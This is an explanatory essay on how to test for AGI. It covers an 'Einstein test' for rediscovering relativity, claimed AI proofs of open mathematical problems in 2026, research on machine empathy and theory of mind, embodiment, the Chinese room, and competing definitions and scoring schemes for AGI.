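Human abilities tend to occur together, but a program might derive general relativity and still be unable to read a bus timetable. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from a theory that holds at low energies and searches systematically for deeper theories that reduce to it. Similar software, set up to search for theories of gravity that agree with special relativity and reduce to Newton's law, might list Einstein's equations among its results but would be useless for anything else.

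The committee that reviews the design under the ACM protocol could object that the programmers supplied much of the insight by choosing what to search. But a hint built into a program's architecture is harder to spot than one in a prompt.

A narrow system would have more trouble passing the Turing test than the physics test, because the judge can change the subject at any time. Requiring a system to pass both tests still might not exclude narrow systems. A developer could connect a theory-searching program to a chatbot, and the combination might pass both and still be unable to learn a new job.

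A pseudonymous Substack essay, also called *The Einstein Test*, raises a broader objection. Einstein reached his equations through physical intuition, philosophical convictions, Grossmann's help and years of mistakes, and the equations alone don't show whether a machine did anything comparable. A lookup table that returned general relativity when given the physics of 1911 would pass without understanding anything.

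This resembles Block's objection to the Turing test, but it is weaker here. Block's programmers can fill in their table because they know how to hold a conversation. Only someone who already knew general relativity could fill in a table for the physics test, and the cutoff is meant to exclude that knowledge. As long as the cutoff holds, a pass can't come from a stored answer, though it could still come from luck.

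### One target, many attempts

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving at general relativity in any one run. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 1,000 independent runs, and more than 99% over 5,000. The ACM protocol doesn't say how many runs the developers may start. If they start thousands and show the committee only the one that worked, they have done much of the system's task themselves by using their modern education to pick out the right theory.

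Picking out the right idea may be harder than producing it. Shalyt and colleagues write that new ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space. They think the scarce skill is judging which ones are worth pursuing, and that machines have little to learn it from because physicists rarely write down how they do it. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece on the 1901 version of the test, gives an example. A model trained on the physics of the time might include "perhaps there is no ether" among dozens of explanations, but the author doubts that it would favor that one.

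A fair rule would let a system try and discard any number of theories, as Einstein did, but the system itself would have to choose which one to submit. Its developers would have to report every run.

Using several breakthroughs that the developers haven't seen would make luck a less likely explanation, but the test would still need to count attempts. With one attempt at each of five targets, the system in the example would have one chance in 10¹⁵ of getting all five. With 1,000 attempts at each, it would get all five about 10% of the time, and with 5,000 attempts about 97% of the time.

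Testing several discoveries would make a stray hint less damaging, since a careless remark about curved space wouldn't help the system with quantum mechanics. But few discoveries are suitable, so a team could guess most of the candidates and prepare for all of them. Each discovery also needs its own cutoff date, and therefore its own training run. A leak common to all the runs, such as example answers written by a modern model, could help with every discovery. And testing five discoveries in theoretical physics would show no more than testing one about whether the system can do ordinary tasks.

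Shalyt and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover. Testers could make as many as they wanted, from easy to very hard, and the answers would not already be published anywhere. The drawback is that someone has designed each world to have laws worth finding, so the system can assume from the start that a neat answer exists, whereas Einstein had no such guarantee.

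Benrimoh and colleagues propose a second stage for systems that succeed on the historical cases. They would train these systems on everything known today, then give them unsolved problems, starting with mathematics and physics, where people can verify a solution. They would then see whether the systems could also handle medical or political problems. AI companies have already tried the mathematical part without the historical stage.

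### Open mathematical problems in 2026

Shalyt and colleagues mention two results that came out by July. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Fable's construction was hard to understand at first, but people later worked out the geometry behind it and generalised it. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the formulas.

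On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI says it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof. If the proof is correct, the magazine considers it the most important by an AI so far, "by a significant margin".

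The headlines left out a limitation of the proof. It covers only a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains. The Clay Institute's formulation includes this case as statements (C) and (D), but most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean a fluid with no such force. That version, covered by statements (A) and (B), remains open, according to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026).

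The agents worked under easier conditions than the Einstein test would allow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort on 1 September because of a false rumour that others had already resolved two of the Millennium problems. The Einstein test rules out any such hint that an answer exists. Even if OpenAI did not tell its agents about the rumour, a company that believes a problem can be solved will spend more on solving it.

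OpenAI also spent heavily. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimates would have cost a customer about $22 million. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives a total of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems attempted, so more than half went into other problems. Outsiders can't work out a success rate without knowing how many of those attempts failed. But a large number of attempts matters less here than in the 1911 test, because software can reject a wrong proof without knowing the right one, and no existing software can do this for a new theory of nature.

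The software in this case is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and that the proof written for human readers makes the same argument as the code.

As of December 2026, outside experts had done only part of this checking. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean code don't match. In one lemma, the written proof states a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code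 contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released its model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so that experts could start studying them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem.

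At first OpenAI published neither the Yang–Mills proof nor the code. In his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Peter Woit complained that nobody could tell from the press release exactly what the model had proved. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists, chosen by OpenAI, declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The committee had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem, and had published the code. Its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released.

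Even if all these proofs are correct, people set the problems. NewsNowGR argues that the Navier–Stokes result does not satisfy the Einstein test for this reason. It quotes the Greek writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who says AI systems have shown that they can find a solution once someone else has framed the problem and told them where to look, but that people still have to decide which problems are worth framing.

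The Yang–Mills proof fits this description well. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

These results still affect how much a pass in the 1911 test would show. From 1913 to 1915 Einstein was working on something close to a set problem, to find equations for the metric that hold in any coordinates and reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. A system that can settle an open question about Navier–Stokes might solve this problem quickly. If the committee's guidance put the problem in that form, a pass would add little to what the mathematical results already suggest.

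Solving a problem is sometimes hard to distinguish from questioning its premises. Experts had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so a system that disproved it would have overturned something they believed. But they called it a hypothesis and knew it might be false. Few physicists in 1904 thought of absolute time as a hypothesis that might be false. Huxiu compares absolute time to a condition printed on an exam paper, which candidates use without thinking to question it.

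## Do these tests leave out empathy, a body or experience?

Many people would say that the physics test and the Turing test measure the wrong thing, because a machine could pass either one and still lack something essential to human intelligence. It could question absolute time and work out general relativity without understanding why the person next to it is crying. It could also win the imitation game by describing a grief it has never felt.

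The British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made this argument in a 1949 lecture, a year before Turing published his game. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". On this view, even an excellent sonnet would not be enough, because it matters how the machine produced it. The same would apply to a theory of gravity. Einstein called his idea about the falling man the happiest thought of his life, and he said he had heart palpitations when his equations gave the right figure for Mercury. By Jefferson's standard, a machine that produced the same equations without caring whether they were true would hardly have matched Einstein's mind.

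In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people make sense of the world through bodies that have needs, and that a program without a body can't tell which facts matter.

No prominent critic seems to have faulted the Einstein test in particular for leaving out empathy. The closest objection comes from the pseudonymous author of the Substack essay mentioned earlier, who complains that correct equations don't reveal how a machine reached them. This objection is more about understanding than empathy. The author also concedes that nobody can observe the inside of a mind from outside. If so, the objection applies equally to every other test, including an oral examination of Einstein.

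### Three things called empathy

"Empathy" covers several things that usually occur together in people. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, distinguish understanding what someone thinks or feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person enough to want their suffering to stop.

Even in people, understanding what someone feels doesn't always come with wanting to help them or sharing the feeling. A good con artist knows what his victim hopes and fears, but uses that knowledge to take her money. A tired nurse may understand that a patient is frightened and want to help him without feeling any fear herself. Researchers have plenty of evidence about whether machines can understand what people feel, but almost none about whether machines want to help or share those feelings.

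### Recognising what someone feels

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and asks whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Others ask what to do in a situation, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The right answers come from experts or psychological theories. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025, and the researchers compared the average scores with published scores from earlier groups of people.

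| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| How best to handle an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| How to deal with your own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to a colleague's or client's feelings | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The models may have trained on the questions from the first three tests, because the full lists are online. But copyright restricts the questions about dealing with your own feelings, and the models led by 30 points there, as large a lead as on any other test. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain the whole gap.

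In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both an old version and a new one. Their average scores were nearly the same, at 62% and 63%, but the results for individual tests differed widely. People got 93% on ChatGPT's version of the first test, compared with 69% on the original, and only 47% on its version of the third, compared with 68%. A separate group of readers rated only 12% of the new scenarios as highly similar to an existing one.

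These results show that the models contain a lot of knowledge about emotions, at least as Western psychologists describe them. But the test questions are short and tidy, and each includes the right answer among its options. When a friend says "I'm fine" in the wrong tone, a person has to work out what the friend feels without a list of options. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models show *cognitive empathy*, accurate reasoning about feelings, and say that their findings don't address whether a machine can share anyone's feelings.

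### Theory of mind

A related ability is *theory of mind*, working out what other people believe and want, and using this to predict what they will do. In the classic test, a child hears a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look when she returns. Most children under about four say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children realise that Sally doesn't know it has moved, so they say the basket.

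Leading models now often pass tests based on short stories like this one but still do worse than people on harder tests, with more characters and longer chains of events, according to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026). The difficulty may have little to do with working out what characters believe. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a verified record of what had happened in each story, it came close to human performance on two of the tests, so it had apparently struggled more with keeping track of events.

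Critics suspect that even the successes come from familiar wording. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. The model he tested still said that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites his result and reports that most researchers in the field have reached sceptical conclusions. Some of this evidence is out of date, because newer models work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared these models with older ones on stories modelled on Ullman's, and concluded that reasoning makes performance more robust.

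The most careful sceptical experiment tests for consistent reasoning as well as right answers. A theory of mind should apply across situations, so someone who has one should reason in the same way about fruit and about films. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two imaginary worlds. In one, a man called Jason can open a box beside him or a basket 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. In the other, he can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and film genres replace the kinds of fruit. Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other, and the researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations.

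In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of human reasoning better than they matched any simpler rule. But its answers about fruit predicted its answers about films poorly. The correlation was 0.48 for what Jason would do, where 1 would mean that one set fully predicted the other. When GPT-4o inferred Jason's beliefs and preferences from his choice, the correlation was 0.78 for his beliefs and only 0.18 for his likes and dislikes. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model has no single, abstract theory of how minds work.

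This is good evidence of brittleness, but the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. Crossing a room takes less than a minute, while seeing the later film means waiting another 85 minutes. A sensible person might predict that Jason would cross the room but wouldn't wait for the later film. The rules used as the standard don't account for this difference. The model was also two years old when the results came out.

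Another criticism is that these tests check whether a model can state what someone thinks, but not whether it acts on the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Over many rounds, the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 could explain this when asked, but it did not take turns when it played. A person who could describe other people's wishes perfectly but never took them into account would not seem empathetic.

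### Kind words from a machine

People often find replies written by AI more compassionate than replies written by people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion on average, and the volunteers' replies 3.47. They preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written each reply, and 62% of the time when they did.

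The comparison put the volunteers at a disadvantage because they normally help callers by telephone, where they can use their voices and ask questions. The judges were also onlookers who had not had the experiences themselves.

Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then let them choose a reply from a person or an AI. In the first three studies, people chose the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they received more highly, by almost a full point on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. Research assistants had written the human replies in those studies, forty each. The difference shrank to about a fifth of a point when the experimenters used better human replies, some of them by crisis responders, so much of the AI's advantage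 in these experiments came from the weakness of the original human replies.

How empathic a reply seems depends on who people think wrote it, as well as on the words. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had an AI write every reply but told some participants that a person had written theirs. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human was responsible, and rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected the writer had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which are the parts of empathy that readers doubt a machine has. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds more widely that people rate the machine's words more highly, but give lower ratings to replies labelled as AI and still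 prefer empathy from humans.

Anat Perry, one of the psychologists behind the nine studies, had argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. One of her reasons is that people have limited time and energy, so their attention shows that you matter to them, whereas a chatbot can give the same attention to everyone at once. But Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had.

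These studies can't show whether a machine shares a feeling or cares, because they measure how a reply affects its reader. The same words would have the same effect whether or not the writer felt anything. Wenger and colleagues state that AI has no emotional experience, but they assume this rather than test it.

There is no accepted test for shared feeling. Caring may be easier to investigate, because it should affect what a system does. We believe people care when they give something up to help, or help without being asked. One could look for similar behaviour in a machine, but it would be hard to interpret. A chatbot gives up nothing by being patient, and its developers may have trained it to offer help unprompted.

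### Does general intelligence need a body?

Neither the 1911 test nor the Turing test requires a system to touch anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to this around 1990 and proposed a *Total Turing Test*. A robot has to do everything that people can do with objects and with one another, so well that people can't tell it from a person. The test has no five-minute limit and in principle lasts a lifetime.

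Harnad's reason was that words have to connect to things. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would pass from one set of meaningless marks to another and never find out what any of them refer to. He thought a system must be able to pick out actual horses before the word "horse" can mean anything to it. He also suspected that no machine could keep up a lifelong correspondence without such abilities. Language models have learned to do much more from text alone than this suggests, though the longest Turing test trial described earlier lasted less than two hours.

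Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a much simpler physical test, in which a robot enters an ordinary but unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, identify the coffee machine, find coffee and a mug, add water and press the right buttons. An adult visitor could do this in a few minutes, and most people would not think of it as a test of intelligence.

Going into 2026, robots could do parts of Wozniak's test. Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made mistakes. In November the company showed a robot making espresso for a whole day on a machine it had practised with. That autumn, 1X began taking orders for a household robot called NEO, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. No company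 appears to have shown a robot combining these skills in one unfamiliar house after another without a human operator, as Wozniak asks. In the same period, AI systems went from winning gold medals in school mathematics competitions to producing announced proofs of famous open problems.

The coffee test can reveal a weakness that both text-based tests miss. As a definition, though, it is both too loose and too strict, as these tests usually are. A robot that can do nothing but make coffee could pass. A physicist paralysed from the neck down would fail both it and the Total Turing Test, even if she could work out general relativity for herself. Her case suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move now, but leaves open whether it depends on having once learned through a body, as most people with paralysis did.

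At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggested two ways to start building a thinking machine. One is to teach it an abstract activity such as chess. The other is to give it the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one would teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass any conversational test without understanding the conversation. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by shape and sends back the ones the rules specify. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are talking to a native speaker. But Searle understands neither the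 questions nor his answers, and he is doing exactly what a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Searle's argument goes further than Ned Block's, which relies on a lookup machine that a limit on size would rule out. Searle's rulebook can contain any program, including one that fits on a laptop and works out each answer by reasoning.

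The main objection, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand English, so it proves little that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the whole system might. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand Chinese, but that he couldn't consult it, just as he can't consult the part of his brain that controls his balance.

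The systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from what the man in the room knows, but not that the system understands anything. Each side relies on a conviction about what understanding is.

Another answer to Searle is to put the room inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought this changed nothing, because the camera would only send him more symbols. Harnad accepted Searle's argument against pure programs but thought it didn't apply to a robot, because turning light into signals is a physical process that a man shuffling symbols can't carry out.

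The room in Searle's thought experiment answers every question as well as a native speaker would, so he does not predict that a machine would fail these tests. If he is right, a machine could pass the Turing test, rediscover general relativity and do every office job in the world without understanding anything.

### Turing's answers

Turing replied to Jefferson's lecture in his paper. He argued that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing saw no reason to be stricter with machines.

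Turing also imagined an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine agrees that it scans but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that Jefferson would not dismiss answers like these as a simple trick. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

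Language models can now hold this conversation easily, and most people who have heard them do it have not decided that they are conscious. We have good reason to treat people and machines differently. I assume you feel pain partly because you talk about it, but also because you have a body and nervous system like mine, and because nobody had to teach you to wince. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain and grief. It would talk about them fluently whether or not it felt anything, so its fluency is very weak evidence that it does. Turing's comparison with other people is much more convincing for a machine that did not learn to talk by copying people.

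Turing separately answered what he called "arguments from various disabilities", which are claims that a machine will never do some particular thing. His list includes being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought that people who made these claims were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had very little memory and did one job each. This was a shrewd reply, and many claims about what computers can't do have since turned out to be wrong.

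Turing conceded that one could perhaps build a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream, but thought it would be idiotic to try. The inability mattered to him only because it might make other things harder, such as friendship between a person and a machine. He also noted that many of these objections are Jefferson's argument in another form. When someone shows that a machine can do what a critic said it couldn't, the critic tends to say that its method is too mechanical to count. Critics could say the same if a machine derived general relativity, even though that would be a clear case of "something really new".

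### When does the objection succeed?

If AGI means a humanlike mind, the objection succeeds. A system that feels nothing doesn't have such a mind, however many theories it discovers, and both tests would wrongly pass it. It would also be odd to expect current methods to produce such a mind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers are "building alien beings".

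If AGI means a range of capabilities, the objection mostly doesn't apply. Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase, deliberately left consciousness out of his definition, and Ben Goertzel wanted a label that avoided Searle's argument. In this sense, a system can be AGI without having feelings. People may still want to know whether a powerful system cares about them, but that is a separate question.

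Leaving out empathy is harder to justify for Hassabis than for Gubrud, because Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive ability that people have. Recognising what someone feels is surely one of these abilities. It requires inference from evidence, some people do it better than others, and psychologists study it as a form of cognition. A system that rediscovered general relativity but could not tell a joke from an insult would fail his definition. The 1911 test would not detect this inability, and the Turing test would detect it only if the judge happened to probe for it.

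Caring is harder to count as an ability because it concerns what someone wants. A surgeon can have every skill her work requires without much affection for her patients. Sharing a feeling is even harder to count as an ability because it is an experience.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that human judgement depends partly on feeling. He described a patient whose emotions became flat after surgeons removed a brain tumour. The man still scored well on intelligence tests and could list the options in any situation, but he could no longer choose sensibly between them, and he lost his job and his savings. If Damasio is right, a machine without feelings might make similarly bad decisions, which a long enough test of practical work would expose. Or it might reach good decisions in another way, in which case feeling is part of how people think but not a capability the machine lacks.

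## Which other definitions of AGI are in use, and how do they judge the same system?

Companies and researchers who use the term AGI today mostly define it by what a system can do, not by whether it has feelings, but they disagree about what to measure. Some count the paid work a system can do, some compare it with a percentile of people, some score it on a list of mental abilities, and some measure how quickly it learns something new. The same model can be judged very differently depending on the definition.

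### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, written into its charter in 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is even harder to test.

The Charter definition is attractive because customers pay for results, so a machine that did most paid work better than people would leave little room to argue that it relied on tricks or memorised answers. But the Charter leaves open several decisions needed to measure this.

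A tester would need a list of all paid work and a way to weight the items. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, with 60 carers and builders who earn $30,000 a year, 30 office workers who earn $60,000 and 10 specialists who earn $200,000. A system that outperforms the office workers and specialists but can't lift anything does the work of 40 people in 100, which isn't "most" work by headcount. But those 40 people earn $3.8 million of the $5.6 million wage bill, or 68%, so the system does do most work by wages. Counting tasks can also give a different result from counting jobs. A system that could do only nine-tenths of the tasks in every job would do 90% of the tasks but couldn't fully take over any job.

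The value of work also changes when machines start doing it. Once software translates documents for pennies, translation makes up a smaller share of valuable work. A system could therefore move further from meeting the definition by succeeding at a job. Valuing work at a fixed year's wages would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the year.

Even a clean measurement might not show generality. Because the definition is in the plural, ten thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, could satisfy it together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves economic value out of its definition because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. It uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

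### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares nine earlier definitions, including Turing's game and Wozniak's coffee test, and replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid. The grid classifies systems by generality, which is either narrow or general, and by performance. An *emerging* system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A *competent* system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an *expert* system the 90th, and a *virtuoso* system the 99th. A *superhuman* system outperforms all humans.

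*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces some of the examples, including the spelling checker Grammarly as an expert narrow system and Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow systems. General systems ranked much lower. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the best language models of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI includes it in its definition of AGI.

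The grid makes many arguments easier to settle, since two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may agree that it is emerging but not competent. Its weakness is how it handles generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to having only two values for generality and proposed five levels, one of which requires mastery of a majority of human cognitive domains. Someone still has to list those domains and decide how to weight them.

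Feng and colleagues used a simpler scale with three levels. Level 1 AGI was the state of the art in 2024, and a system reaches Level 2 when it can fully replace people in real-world tasks. By their lowest standard, AGI had already arrived in 2024, so calling a system AGI is not very informative unless you also give its level.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by DeepMind researchers, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and treats this as the same thing as "competent AGI". But "competent AGI" is a higher standard, because it compares the system with the median *skilled* adult. The median adult can't write a computer program, so a model that writes mediocre code would pass the first comparison. It would fail the second, where the median is a working programmer.

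Genewein and colleagues also point out that people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human ability rises over time. They define AGI by the abilities of today's individuals. Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than Morris and colleagues' top level, which a system reaches by outperforming every individual. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

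A tester can define "human-level" by naming a reference group, as doctors do when they compare a child's height with other children of the same age, although the choice of group decides some of the results. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes too far when it argues that "human-level" can't define anything because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to provide a reference point.

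### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed a way to do the comparison properly in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting impulses.

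Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions that an outside body has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of the system instead of a single score.

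Burnell and colleagues don't say where on the profile AGI begins. They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Most people in the sample would fail even the lower standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share must be higher, though still a minority.

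Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off the list because they think judging whether a new idea is good is too subjective to measure well. They test related abilities instead, such as flexible thinking. Demis Hassabis, who heads their company, treats invention as the main sign of AGI. A system with a perfect profile could therefore still be unable to pass the 1911 test.

So far the profile is a plan, and its published examples describe hypothetical systems. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some of the missing tests.

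### Hendrycks's ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for real models. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for patterns in a century of ability-test results. The theory sorts mental abilities into broad groups of narrower skills that a tester can examine. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell.

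They ended up with ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
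| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could remember later what it learned in one conversation. A typical question is "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" Users compensate by pasting everything relevant into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. They argue that pasting in text stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

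This scheme can give very little weight to abilities that matter a great deal in daily life. Working out what other people believe, which the Sally and Anne test examines in children, is worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5 got both points.

### What another weighting does

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The totals depend heavily on the weights. An employer who mainly wants a research assistant might give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and split the remaining 40% equally between the other seven abilities. GPT-5 would earn 18 + 20 + 20 = 58 points on the first three. It has 28 of 70 possible marks, or 40%, on the other seven, which would add 16 of the remaining 40 points and bring its total to 74.

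Someone who wants an employee to learn on the job might instead give each of the three memory abilities a weight of 20%. GPT-5 then earns 8 + 0 + 8 = 16 points on memory. It has 49 of 70 marks on the other abilities, which carry the remaining 40% of the weight and add 28 points, so the same model's total is now 44.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics: 20% each | 41 | 74 |
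| The three memory abilities: 20% each | 24 | 44 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under every weighting, so the evidence of progress is solid. The distance left to 100 is much less certain. The choice of weights doesn't affect which systems pass, though, because a system with full marks on every part scores 100 under any weighting.

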